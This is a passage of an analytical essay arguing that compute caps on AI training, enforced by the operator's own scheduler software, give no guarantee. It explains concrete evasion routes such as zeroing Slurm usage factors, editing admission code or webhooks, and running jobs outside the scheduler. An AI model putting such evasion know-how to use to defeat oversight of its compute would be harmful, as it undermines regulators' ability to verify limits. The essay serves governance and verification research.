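# Why data-center software controls give no guarantee against the operator who runs them

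## Who controls what in an AI data center

An AI data center is a building, or a group of neighboring buildings, that houses thousands of accelerators, which are chips made for AI computation, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). To train a large AI model, a developer runs a single calculation on many of these chips for weeks. The size of that calculation, counted in arithmetic operations, is a rough proxy for how capable and risky the finished model may be. Three US states therefore use this measure to decide which developers their AI safety laws cover, and some researchers have studied how governments might verify an international cap on training computation.

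Something inside the data center has to enforce a cap on computing. The obvious candidate is the software that already runs the data center, because it decides which jobs start and how many chips they use, and keeps the records. But in several of the largest data centers, the company whose computing the cap would limit administers this software. Elsewhere, the administrator could be a state that has signed a treaty. How much an outsider can rely on the cap therefore depends on who can change which parts of the system.

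### From the chip to the logs

The lowest layer is the accelerator. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training a language model, describes a typical arrangement in which each server held eight GPUs (the accelerators) and two CPUs, and a fast network joined the servers. Every accelerator runs firmware, a program stored on the device that starts it up and manages functions such as power draw and clock speed. The chip's maker writes the firmware and normally signs it cryptographically so that the chip will not load a version from anyone else. Data center administrators are less able to rewrite this layer than any other, and hardware attestation (a chip's signed statement about its own identity and software) relies on this.

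The next layer is the server's operating system, which is almost always Linux. It allots memory, starts and stops programs, and loads the driver that programs use to reach a GPU. Many data centers add a hypervisor, software that divides a physical machine into isolated virtual machines, each with its own operating system. Cloud companies use hypervisors so that customers can share a server without reading each other's data. Even a customer with complete control inside a virtual machine sees only the hardware that the hypervisor exposes. A company that uses a whole site for its own training often runs no hypervisor.

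The layers so far each concern a single machine. The scheduler is the software that decides which jobs run on which machines, and when. A common one is Slurm, an open-source program developed by the company SchedMD. SchedMD's *Quick Start User Guide* lists three functions for Slurm: allocating machines to users for a time, starting and monitoring their work there, and managing the queue when users request more machines than are available. A controller program on a central machine makes these decisions, and a helper program on every server carries them out. Some of the biggest companies write their own schedulers. Meta ran the Llama 3 job under one called MAST, which handles training across its data centers worldwide.

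A site with 100,000 accelerators, eight to a server, has 12,500 servers, and nobody configures them by hand. Management software installs the operating systems, issues accounts and keys, and copies each settings change to every machine. Anyone with full rights to this software can change every server at the site from one computer.

Every layer also writes logs. According to Slurm's *Accounting and Resource Limits*, the scheduler can record every job, and every step within a job, in a text file or a database. Unless someone arranges otherwise, that file or database is on a machine in the same data center, and the same administrators control it.

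### One training job, from submission to finish

Suppose a team wants 16,000 GPUs for three weeks. An engineer logs in to a machine that the site keeps for this purpose and submits a script that specifies the program to run, the number of servers and the time needed.

Before the job joins the queue, code called an admission check can accept or refuse it. Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running programs across many machines, runs such checks after it has identified the requester and before it stores the request, according to its documentation. If any check rejects the request, the whole request fails immediately and the user gets an error message. To apply a computing cap, a check could multiply the number of chips by the hours requested and an assumed chip speed, then reject any job above the cap that lacks a permit. But the check can use only the information in the request,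 which need not show whether the job trains a new model or continues an earlier training run.

A quota limits total use, which Slurm measures in resource-minutes, such as one GPU for one minute. SchedMD's *Resource Limits* explains that when a job hits the limit, Slurm makes it wait, refuses it at submission, or kills it partway through, depending on the settings. This is close to what a legal cap requires, but the law limits the number of operations used to train a model, not the minutes used by a job. Training one model can take many jobs. Meta's engineers saved the state of Llama 3 at intervals so that training could resume after a hardware failure, and each resumption can count as a new job in a scheduler. A limit on each job would therefore not limit the total used to train the model. Slurm can instead add up all the jobs of a group, but past use fades from that total over time unless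 an administrator turns this off. The fading helps users share a university cluster fairly, but it is unsuitable for enforcing a fixed legal limit.

Once the job reaches the front of the queue, the controller picks the servers, and the helper program on each one starts the team's code. The chips then exchange data constantly, because each works on part of the calculation and needs the others' results, so an operator can also limit a job through the network. In network isolation, the operator sets the switches so that machines in one group cannot reach machines in another, and a job inside a group of 1,000 chips cannot grow beyond it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) discusses a "fixed set" version, which caps either the number of chips that may communicate or the bandwidth between them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart,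 2024) gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very low-bandwidth connection to the outside, which can carry a model's text answers but not the traffic of a large training run. Switch settings are software, like the other controls, but a low-bandwidth cable is hardware that someone would have to replace. Both papers warn that developers are getting better at training over slow connections, which weakens the method whether the limit is set in software or hardware.

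While a job runs, a usage meter can record how many chips it occupies, for how long and how hard they work. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) says that companies renting out computing already hold billing records and basic technical data of this kind, which are probably enough to distinguish large-scale training from other work and estimate its size. Classifiers can help identify training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites some that did so with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using power consumption, network traffic and the activity of chips and memory. A meter can't stop a job by itself, but it provides the usage figure that a quota system checks against its limit or that an inspector reads.

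Even a meter that no one has tampered with needs a definition of what to count. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modeling the performance of AI clusters, cites a training run on 6,144 of Google's TPU accelerators that used 57.8% of the hardware's peak by one measure and 46.2% by another. The lower figure leaves out work such as recomputing intermediate results to save memory. The higher count is about a quarter larger, so a developer near a compute cap could exceed it under one measure but not the other.

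When the job ends, the helper programs report back, the controller releases the servers, and the accounting database records who ran the job, when, and with what resources. The trained model stays in storage.

### Root

On a Linux machine, the account with unlimited rights is called root, and whoever holds it can read and change any file, stop any program, load a different driver or replace the operating system. The term is also used more broadly, as it is here, for administrative power to read and change any software on a machine, including the machines that host the hypervisor, the scheduler's controller and the accounting database. A cloud customer may well have root inside a virtual machine, but a computing limit depends on who has root on the physical machine that hosts it.

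A cluster cannot work unless somebody has root access. The helper program that the job scheduler Slurm places on each server "must execute as the root user", according to SchedMD's *Quick Start Administrator Guide*, because it starts and manages other people's jobs. SchedMD recommends less powerful accounts for most of Slurm's other parts, but warns that a user with root on the machine that sends out jobs could read the cluster's security keys and then run jobs as root on the whole cluster. Administrators also need root for the daily work of dealing with failed parts, security patches and new drivers.

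Operators also change their software to improve performance. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes how engineers trained the Apertus language models on Alps, a Swiss supercomputer, where communication between the chips limited them more than the chips' own speed. They had to coordinate tuning across the layers of software, down to low-level features of the system, to reach about 80% scaling efficiency on 4,096 GPUs. *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (2025) presents a scheduler written for large training jobs that made a production run on more than 9,600 GPUs 10.6% faster, which is a large gain on a machine that costs billions of dollars. Operators thus have legitimate reasons to rewrite the program that would contain a limit, and a rule that froze the software would make them give up these gains.

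An organization can divide root access among its staff, require two people to approve each use, and record what they do. These are sensible defenses against a rogue employee, but they don't restrict the organization itself, which appoints the approvers and can replace them. It can also remove a limit by having its staff edit a setting or the code behind it.

### Operator, governed party, tenant, verifier

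Any scheme to limit computing involves four roles. The operator is the organization that administers a data center's machines and software, and it has root access. The governed party is the organization whose computing the scheme is meant to limit. A tenant is a customer who runs work on machines that someone else operates. The verifier is the outside party, such as a regulator or a treaty body, that must be convinced the limit is being followed. It administers none of the machines or software and depends on what it can inspect, measure or trust.

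When an AI developer rents its computing from a cloud company, the company being regulated is the developer, and a separate company has root access to the machines. Heim and colleagues build on this separation by having cloud companies keep records on their customers and sometimes refuse them service. But they observe that some leading AI firms run their own data centers or have exclusive partnerships with companies that do. They also count a firm like Meta, which mainly supplies computing to itself, as a provider, and argue that an AI company should not escape the rules by labelling its use internal.

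That closes a legal gap but leaves a practical one, because the operator can itself be the party the controls are meant to govern. Meta trained Llama 3 on its own clusters, with its own scheduler and file system, over a network whose design it says it fully owns. If a cap had applied to that run, the operator and the governed party would have been the same company, with no separate tenant. A state can also hold both roles. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments will play a major part in future AI projects, and they focus on evasion by a well-resourced state.

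### A site with 100,000 accelerators

An invented case makes the rest easier to follow. A company operates a site with 100,000 accelerators for its own use. Each has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and sustains 4 × 10^14 in a long training run. A rule forbids any training run above 10^26 operations without permission, and the site's own scheduler enforces the rule. With the whole site on one run, the arithmetic is short:

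- 100,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second
- 4 × 10^19 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day
- 10^26 ÷ (3.5 × 10^24) ≈ 29 days

A run on a quarter of the site would take about four months to reach the cap.

The figures are illustrative but realistic. For most of its training, Llama 3 used up to 16,384 GPUs, each running at about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, or 41% of its peak. At that rate, 16,384 GPUs would take 67 days of uninterrupted work to complete the training budget of 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and the invented site would take 11. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji et al., 2025) describes the software Meta uses to train across more than 100,000 GPUs. Such a cluster often spans several buildings, and a signal between buildings takes thirty times as long as one within a rack.

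The gap between peak and sustained speed affects how the cap converts into a quota of GPU-minutes. At the sustained rate, 10^26 operations take about 4.2 billion GPU-minutes, but at peak speed they would take only 1.7 billion. A cautious regulator who set the lower quota would stop a normal run at 4 × 10^25 operations, less than half of what the rule allows.

The threshold comes from laws in California, New York and Illinois, which all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains, so its total can span many separate jobs. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, used the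 same number as a reporting threshold, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* credits the order with inspiring the thresholds in later US bills. One of these, California's SB 1047, combined 10^26 operations with a cost above $100 million, according to a California Assembly analysis, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Only a handful of models exceed the threshold today, but Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

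The invented rule is stricter than any of the three state laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) summarizes those laws as centering on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, with Illinois adding a yearly audit by an independent third party. A developer that passes 10^26 operations takes on these duties but may keep training. The invented rule requires the developer to stop and ask permission, and it relies on the developer's own scheduler to enforce the stop.

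## What a guarantee requires, and the argument that operator-run software cannot give one

A company that enforces a computing cap with its own scheduler may well keep to the cap, because it is honest or fears the penalty. A guarantee is a limit that holds whatever the governed party, here the company, does with the powers assumed in the threat model. The threat model is a statement of who might break the rule, what they can do, and which components the verifier trusts. Those components form the trusted base, and they must behave correctly for the guarantee to hold.

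Every guarantee depends on a trusted base, the set of things that must work as assumed for the guarantee to hold. A careful author lists them so that readers who doubt the result know which assumptions to question. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, ask how much undeclared computing an operator could hide from a power meter. They assume that nobody can forge the meter's readings and that the declared work really ran. The operator controls everything else, including the workload, the number formats and the clock speeds. A fault in the trusted base undermines whatever depends on it. *TrustCheckpoints* (2025), a paper on securing small unattended devices, notes that once an attacker compromises the root of trust, which ensures that a device starts in a known-good state, "no downstream software can be trusted".

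Evidence is weaker than a guarantee. An observation is evidence of a violation if it is more likely when someone has broken the rule than when nobody has. Evidence can accumulate until a violation looks very improbable, but it does not make one impossible. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) send a GPU puzzles and infer how busy it is from the solving times. They describe the timings as "heuristic indicators of usage" and do not claim proof. For treaties, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends this weaker kind of standard, modeled on nuclear inspection, in which tampering should leave traces even if nobody can rule it out.

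Whether a penalty deters a company depends on how much the company expects to gain by cheating. A 10% chance of a $1 billion fine costs a cheater $100 million on average. That would deter a company that expects to gain $50 million from breaking the cap, but not one that expects to gain $5 billion.

### Anderson's three requirements

The classic account of what an enforcing mechanism needs is *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, which wanted a single computer to serve users with different security clearances. The study considers a "malicious user", someone with legitimate access who tries to seize control of the operating system by writing programs. It proposes a reference monitor as the defense, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do.

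Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- **It is always invoked.** If the check is off for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
- **It is tamper-proof.** *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) adds that this covers changes by hand as well as by program, since either would leave nothing to certify.
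- **It is small enough to analyze and test completely.** Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

The study then applied the requirements to GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended this check for most of the operating system, so the check was not always invoked. If GCOS III itself is counted as the checking mechanism, it was far too large, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. It also failed the tampering requirement, because testers had already broken into it several times. Anderson put little weight on tests that found no flaw, because a failed attack leaves the security of the system unknown. Likewise, the fact that no one has caught a company breaking a computing cap does not show that the company is complying.

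An operator-run scheduler does no better than GCOS III. Slurm, the scheduler described earlier, checks only the jobs that users submit to it. An administrator with root access can log in to a server and start a program directly, and the GPU will run it even if Slurm has no record of it. Slurm's check is therefore not always invoked. By Anderson's reasoning, both the administrator and any program the administrator can start this way become part of the security apparatus.

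The scheduler isn't tamper-proof either, because an operator with root access can edit or replace it. A less obvious problem is that an inspector would have to verify much more than the admission check that applies the cap. That check might be a few dozen lines long, which an inspector could read in an afternoon, but it works only if the scheduler, the operating system and the management software that installs both also work. The Linux kernel alone has tens of millions of lines. Even an inspector who read all of them would know only what the inspected copy does, and the operator decides which copy the servers run.

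Anderson also listed the conditions the reference monitor depends on: reliable identification of users, protected communications, working hardware and adequate physical security. The Air Force could provide physical security because it owned the computers and wanted the secrets kept. When a company runs its own data center, the guards work for the party being governed.

### One scheduler, three adversaries

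Anderson's procedure for building a secure system starts with deciding which threats it must withstand. Different threats lead to different models of what "secure" means, according to the second volume of the study. The following cases illustrate this using the scheduler at the invented site with 100,000 accelerators. The software stays the same in each case, and only the adversary changes.

Suppose first that an employee wants to use 64 accelerators over a weekend for a private project. The scheduler can refuse an ordinary engineer's job, and the engineer can't alter the scheduler without root access. The trusted base is the control software and the people who administer it. If that software has no exploitable flaw, the limit holds. An administrator is harder to stop, but two-person approval and logs kept by another team help. The company wants to prevent the theft, and everyone else in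 the chain works for the company.

A tenant who tries to exceed a quota is in a similar position. The tenant cannot alter the hypervisor or the scheduler, and the operator loses money if the tenant takes more than it paid for. Cloud security developed around this case. *Toward Confidential Cloud Computing* (Russinovich, Costa and colleagues, 2021) calls protecting the provider's systems from malicious tenants the "more traditional security goal". The paper addresses the reverse problem of protecting a tenant's data from the provider, and uses special hardware to solve it.

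Suppose that the company's management decides to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the cap. Management can order the necessary changes through normal channels. The engineers who maintain the scheduler edit it, a second person approves the edit as policy requires, and the log team records whatever management tells it to record. No intrusion alarm goes off because no intrusion has occurred. Every safeguard that worked against the rogue employee is still in place, but the adversary now controls it. Unless the threat model includes a trusted component that the company does not control, the trusted base is empty and there is no guarantee.

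Some staff might refuse or inform the regulator, and a large company can't count on everyone's silence. That risk constrains management, but it doesn't come from the software.

A state that runs its own data centers is in the same position as any other operator, but with more resources and more power over its employees. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) use such a state as their threat model and ask for methods that work "even against states determined to conceal non-compliance".

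A regulation that counts the operator's own scheduler as a safeguard, without explaining why the operator deserves trust, rules out the operator as an adversary by assumption. The military did the same with its users in 1972, when it gave everyone on a computer the same clearance. As Anderson put it, this eliminated the threat of internal penetration "by definition".

### The argument in three premises

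The case against operator-run software as a guarantee rests on three premises:

1. The operator can change all the software on its machines.
2. That software alone enforces the limit and reports on it.
3. The verifier sees only those reports.

It follows that a cheating operator can send exactly the report that an honest one would send.

The premises describe a common arrangement. Cloud engineers assume that operators have the power described in the first premise. Russinovich and colleagues warn that a cloud operator can imitate a protected environment in software unless that environment is rooted in hardware. Usage counters on the chips are no safer if the operator's software reads them out. Monfared and colleagues point out that a host computer with enough privileges can reset, forge or suppress them. The invented rule satisfies the second premise by design.

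The third premise fits current law fairly well. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, the US and the UK have relied on computing figures that developers report themselves, and have no independent technical way to check them. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), which studies civilian control over military AI, warns that a company that keeps the records can become "a single source of truth the state cannot verify".

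The company that wants 2 × 10^26 operations would need about 58 days at the invented site, and would reach the cap on day 29. An honest company without a permit would stop training by then and might use the chips to answer customers' queries instead. A cheating company would keep training and, for the remaining days, send the records that customer queries would have produced. It knows what those records look like because it has served customers before. It can even run an unmodified copy of the control software on a few spare servers, feed it fake jobs and forward the output.

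The consequence for the verifier can be stated exactly. Let x stand for everything the verifier receives in a year. Let P(x) be the probability of receiving x from an honest operator and Q(x) the probability of receiving it from a cheating one. A test is any rule that assigns to each x a probability t(x) of raising an alarm. Then:

- false-alarm rate = the sum of P(x) · t(x) over all x
- detection rate = the sum of Q(x) · t(x) over all x

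If the cheating operator copies the honest reports perfectly, P and Q are the same distribution, and the two rates are equal for every t. A test that accuses 1% of honest operators catches 1% of cheaters. Testing more often doesn't help. Twelve independent monthly tests at 1% would catch about 11% of cheaters in a year and accuse about 11% of honest operators. Better statistics or a more capable AI model reading the logs can't help either, because the result applies to every rule whose only input is x.

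The result also undermines deterrence. If penalties follow only from these alarms, a company faces the same expected penalty whether it cheats or not. The reports also provide no evidence about whether an operator is cheating in this way, so a regulator who thought there was a 10% chance of it before reading them should still think so afterwards.

A real forgery won't be perfect, but small errors make it only slightly easier to detect. A test's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of reports. If the forgery keeps that distance to 0.02, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate catches at most 3% of cheaters.

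Under these premises, no one can tell an honest company from a careful cheat by its reports, so anyone who wants to defend the guarantee has to reject a premise. It doesn't follow that operators cheat, or that cheating is easy.

### Could the software protect itself?

The first premise would be false if someone could write control software that the operator can run but can't usefully change. A program might be so scrambled that nobody could find the part that applies the cap. Cryptographers call this obfuscation, and a well-known result shows that it has limits.

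*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010, the full version of a 2001 conference paper) describes a perfectly obfuscated program as a "virtual black box", meaning that whatever someone could efficiently compute from its code, they could also compute by submitting inputs and reading outputs. The paper proves that no method can obfuscate every program this well, provided that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and most cryptography depends on them.

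Two programs that share two long secret numbers, a and b, illustrate the idea behind the proof. Program C returns b if its input is a, and otherwise returns zero. Program D takes another program as its input, runs it on a, and returns 1 if the answer is b. Anyone who has the code of both, however scrambled, can feed C into D and get a 1. Someone who can only submit inputs has no code to feed in and practically no chance of guessing a, so to them C looks like a program that always returns zero. The code so reveals something that the inputs and outputs do not. The full proof combines such a pair into one program and strengthens the construction so that anyone with a working version can efficiently recover the original source code.

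This rules out a universal obfuscator, but it may still be possible to obfuscate particular programs usefully. The paper calls its counterexample "somewhat contrived" and proposes weaker definitions that the proof leaves open. One of them, indistinguishability obfuscation, requires only that when two equally long programs do the same thing, their scrambled versions be impossible to tell apart. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2020) showed how to build it from assumptions that cryptographers widely accept.

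The three-premise argument doesn't depend on the 2001 result, which people sometimes cite as proof that software can't be protected from the owner of the machine. The argument would hold even if perfect obfuscation were possible, because obfuscation only hides how a program works, and the operator can bypass the program or give it false inputs without knowing that. If a usage meter were a true black box, with a secret key inside that signed every reading, the operator could not extract the key or forge a signature. But the operator could still run the meter on 1,000 of its accelerators and leave it off the other 99,000. It could also give the meter false data showing that the chips were idle, and the meter would sign the false reading.

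Another approach tries to detect changed software by timing it. *SAGE* (2022) describes a method for GPUs that have no security hardware. The verifier sends the GPU a function and then a series of challenges, and the function answers each with a checksum. If the answers are correct and arrive within the expected time, the verifier accepts the GPU's code as untampered. But the verifier is itself a program on the host's main processor, inside a protected area such as Intel's SGX, so the method still depends on trusted hardware in that processor.

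Gligor and Woo (2019) go further in *Establishing Software Root of Trust Unconditionally*, the strongest challenge to the first premise. They show how to establish that a machine's memory starts with exactly the chosen contents, or else discover that it contains something extra. Their method uses no secrets or trusted hardware modules and works against an adversary with unlimited computing power. But it requires a trusted local verifier, the specifications of the machine's chipset and device controllers, and an outside source of true random numbers.

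Those conditions suit an owner who wants to clear malware from a computer. At the invented site, the regulator would need a trusted device beside each of 12,500 servers, and would have to be sure that each answer came from that server and not from a faster one elsewhere in the building. The result also covers only the state in which a machine starts, and the operator, who still has the machine, can restart it with other software once the device is gone.

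A self-protecting program would defeat the first premise only if it resisted editing and the operator could neither use the accelerators for a large run without it nor falsify what it measures.

### Could hardware do part of the work?

The second premise fails if something other than the operator's software enforces the cap or authenticates the report. The chip maker's signed firmware might do this. It would restore a guarantee only if the operator could not alter the hardware or obtain its keys, and if every large training run depended on that hardware.

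The hardware must also stop the computation when it receives no messages. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes attaching secure devices to AI chips, notes that the owner ultimately controls what information reaches the device and could block an order to stop. The proposal therefore uses licenses that expire, so an authority can halt a company's training by declining to renew them. This design gives the verifier a trusted base again, but one that now includes the chip's maker and whoever issues the licenses.

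### Could the verifier look elsewhere?

One objection to the third premise is that a regulator need not rely on the operator's reports. Baker and colleagues list six other possible sources of assurance: security features in the chips, taps on the network between them, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. In the derivation, each of these adds something to x that the operator did not write.

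Scher and Thiergart describe one way to use such information, which they call compute accounting. The data center records what its chips did, and the verifier checks samples of the record, for example by re-running declared jobs in a separate data center that all parties trust. The aim is to show that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. At the invented site, a separate secret run of 10^26 operations would need about 69 million of the year's 876 million accelerator-hours. To rule it out, the verifier would have to account for more than 92% of the hours, or about 97% if the secret run could reach the chips' peak speed. These percentages assume that the verifier knows how many accelerators the company has, which the verifier can't learn from the operator's software.

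An outside source defeats the premise only if the operator cannot control it and cheating changes what it shows. An independent instrument, such as an energy meter, can meet the first condition but fail the second. On Nvidia A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues produced cheating runs whose energy use was close enough to that of honest runs to pass the meter's test.

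## Changing the settings and the code that admits jobs

The first premise of the argument is that the operator can change all the software on its machines. This does not require an unusually skilled cheat, since the manuals of the common schedulers describe such changes as routine administration. The schedulers were designed to let many users share expensive machines, so they give administrators the means to raise a limit, grant an exception or substitute a different check. A company that used these programs to enforce a computing cap could exceed the cap with the same built-in functions.

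### Limits in Slurm

Slurm keeps its limits in an ordinary MySQL or MariaDB database. According to SchedMD, it doesn't enforce them until an administrator turns enforcement on. Later edits to the limits take effect immediately.

A limit can also stay in the database and have no effect. Administrators can define the same limit at several levels, and Slurm uses the first one it finds in a fixed order. In SchedMD's example, a user's own entry allows four running jobs, but the policy for a group of machines allows 20, and Slurm applies the limit of 20. An inspector who checked only the user's entry would wrongly conclude that the limit was four.

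Slurm can also multiply a job's running time by a usage factor before counting it against a quota. A factor of 2 doubles the time counted, and a factor of 0 counts none of it. A university might use 0 for low-priority jobs that fill idle machines. At the invented site, the cap works out to about 4.2 billion GPU-minutes. A training run of twice the permitted size would take about 8.4 billion, but with a factor of 0 it would add nothing to the recorded total.

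SchedMD's *User Permissions* describes three ranks of people who can make such changes. A coordinator manages one account and can change limits within it, but Slurm doesn't let them raise job limits above those of the parent account. The next rank is called "operator", which here means a person, not the organization that runs the site. An operator in this sense can change or remove any entry in the database and promote others to the same rank. An administrator, whom no rank in Slurm can overrule, can do all of this and can also alter anything on the scheduler's controller with root powers.

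Slurm's design also makes it hard for an outsider to tighten a limit quickly. When an administrator lowers a limit, Slurm applies it to later jobs but does not cancel running jobs to meet it. If a regulator ordered the hypothetical site to halve its cap, a month-long run that had started the day before could continue.

A quota counts minutes, so a rule about permits would more likely go into Slurm's admission check. According to SchedMD's *Job Submit Plugin API*, when a user submits a job, the controller calls a function and passes it the details the user supplied. The function can change those details, and it can reject the job by returning an error. Each site can write its own function as a short script. The controller won't start if the script is invalid, but if the script breaks or disappears later, the controller uses the last version that worked. Other installations may be less strict.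 TensorWave, which rents out AI computing, warns its customers that if a custom script fails to load, it may do nothing when a job arrives.

Sites can also write the check in C, the language Slurm is written in. This is a documented feature, and SchedMD says the simplest way to do it is to replace one of the supplied checks with the site's own code and rebuild the program.

### Limits in Kubernetes

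Kubernetes also has quotas, which a cluster administrator creates. *Resource Quotas* gives the example of a four-GPU cap on a namespace, the part of a cluster assigned to one team. Later changes to a quota do not affect work that Kubernetes has already accepted. The Kubernetes guidance also recommends restricting who can delete quotas, but this protects a limit only if the administrator wants to keep it.

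Administrators can put more complicated rules in a webhook, a separate program that Kubernetes calls over the network. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* describes the exchange. An administrator first registers the webhook and specifies which requests it should receive. When a matching request reaches the API server, which handles all ordinary requests, the server sends the details to the webhook. The webhook returns the request's identifier and either true (allow) or false (reject).

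If the webhook doesn't answer within the time limit, ten seconds by default, a setting called the failure policy determines what happens. The default, "Fail", rejects the request, while "Ignore" lets it through. "Fail" is the right choice for a legal cap, but it lets a broken webhook stop all new work at a site. Some developers would rather risk missing a check. KEDA's *Admission Webhooks*, the manual for an add-on that adjusts the number of running programs to match demand, gives "Ignore" as the default in version 2.13. An administrator can also exempt people from a check. One example in the Kubernetes documentation skips the webhook for any user with a "breakglass", or emergency access, permission.

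Because a webhook can run outside the cluster, a regulator could run the check on its own server, where the company couldn't edit the code. But the company would still run the API server, which determines which requests to forward and acts on the answers. The company could also delete the webhook's registration. Kubernetes does not normally run admission checks on changes to the checks, because a faulty check could then block its own repair. Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control* calls this the "self-protection gap".

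In May 2026, Kubernetes (2026) announced an experimental feature meant to close the gap, with policies that are "always on, full stop". The policies are files on the disk of the machine that runs the API server, which loads them before it accepts any requests. Even an administrator with full rights in the API can't change or remove them without access to that disk. The design proposal, Kubernetes' *KEP-5793*, lists malicious deletion by cluster administrators among the problems it addresses.

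Anyone who can write to the disk can still edit the files, and the server loads valid changes while it runs, checking for them at least once a minute by default. The feature therefore limits the power to change a policy to a smaller group of employees at the same company.

### Work that starts without a check

Some work, such as the API server itself, has to start before any admission check exists. Kubernetes therefore provides static pods, which the helper program on each server starts directly from a local file. Kubernetes' *Static Pods* (2026) explains that the API server neither observes nor controls them. The helper then tries to create an entry for the work, called a mirror pod, in the API server's list. Deleting this entry does not stop the work. The entry is a useful record, but it depends on a helper program that the operator can modify.

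Slurm's design also allows the direct root login described earlier. An optional module blocks logins by users who have no job on a server, but SchedMD's *pam_slurm_adopt* notes that the module always admits root, before it checks Slurm's configuration.

Even ordinary users may be able to bypass Slurm without root access. CoreWeave, one of the largest AI cloud companies, warned in December 2026 that its version of Slurm does not set up this module automatically. Until a customer sets it up, anyone with a login key for the servers can start work outside Slurm, and Slurm's accounting will not include that work. The customer can fix this in its configuration, which makes its users go through Slurm but does not restrict root.

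A hypervisor's limit on how many GPUs a tenant's virtual machine can use is also a setting in the physical machine's configuration. An administrator of that machine can raise the limit, create another virtual machine or run a program outside any virtual machine. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* describes special hardware that keeps even a malicious hypervisor from reading a tenant's virtual machine. This protects the tenant's data from the operator but does not limit how many GPUs the operator uses for itself.

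### What each route leaves behind

Suppose management at the hypothetical site wants to go ahead with its run of 2 × 10^26 operations, which is twice the cap. It can change a setting, edit the code that admits jobs, or start the run outside the scheduler.

Changing a setting takes the least work and leaves the most records. If an administrator raises the quota, Slurm's database records who did it and when. If the administrator sets the usage factor to zero instead, the quota looks untouched, but the job's record still lists its servers and hours. An accurate copy of either record would expose the run. But the company controls the database, and Slurm has an option that enforces limits without storing information about jobs. Large sites also adjust their limits often, so an inspector would have to ask the reason for each change.

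If the company modifies the admission code, all the settings can still look correct. The quota is still 4.2 billion GPU-minutes, and the file the regulator reviewed still contains the rule, but the running program has an extra line that lets one project through. The altered program has a different hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and the company's code archive probably shows who wrote the line. But the company administers that archive and would also report the hash. A modified webhook would be just as hard to notice from its answers, since an improper "true" looks the same as a proper one.

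Work run outside the scheduler needs no change to a limit and produces no job record. It is less convenient, though, because hardware fails often in a run on tens of thousands of chips, and engineers rely on a scheduler to restart the work. So the company would probably install a second copy of Slurm, which is free, on the servers it wanted to hide. The official scheduler would show those servers as missing or under repair. The run would still draw electricity and send traffic across the network, and instruments that the company doesn't administer may detect some of this.

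### Approvals and signatures

Two-person approval is the usual defense against a rogue administrator. Google Cloud uses multi-party controls so that no single staff account, even a stolen one, can cause the harms Google wants to prevent. Google designed these controls to stop dishonest insiders and outside attackers, not Google acting as a company, which is reasonable for a system meant to protect Google and its customers.

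A rule requiring two people to approve each change would not bind management at the hypothetical site, because management appoints the approvers. A regulator could require the second approver to be one of the regulator's employees, so that management could not simply order the approval. But the approval system runs on the company's machines, where an administrator with root access can edit the scheduler directly without submitting the change for approval.

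Signing the configuration moves the same problem to the code that checks the signature. The verifier would use a private key to sign a file of approved limits, and the scheduler would check the signature before applying them. The company can't forge the signature, but it can remove the check or replace the verifier's public key with its own. It might also restore an older signed file with a higher limit, unless the scheduler rejects outdated versions. The signature can restrain the company only if the verifier holds the signing key and something else protects the program that checks the signature. If the company holds the key, the signature restrains only its employees.

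### Thompson's compiler

A regulator might ask the company to publish that program's source code, the text that programmers write and can read. Slurm and Kubernetes are already open source, so the company would be revealing only its own changes. Servers mostly run machine code, which a program called a compiler produces from the source. An inspector who has read the source still has to find out whether the machine code on the servers matches it.

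Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained in 1984 why this is harder than it looks. The argument comes from *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the lecture Thompson gave on receiving the Turing Award, and it proceeds in stages:

1. Someone alters a compiler so that it recognizes the source code of the login program and adds a secret password while translating it. The login program's source is clean, but the machine code accepts the password. Anyone who reads the compiler's source can see the trick.
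2. Compilers are programs too, and developers normally use the old version of a compiler to translate the source of the new one. The attacker therefore adds a second alteration, which recognizes the compiler's own source and inserts both alterations into the result.
3. The attacker compiles this version once, installs it and restores the original source code. Both source texts are now clean. The installed compiler still contains the trick and passes it on to every later version that it compiles.

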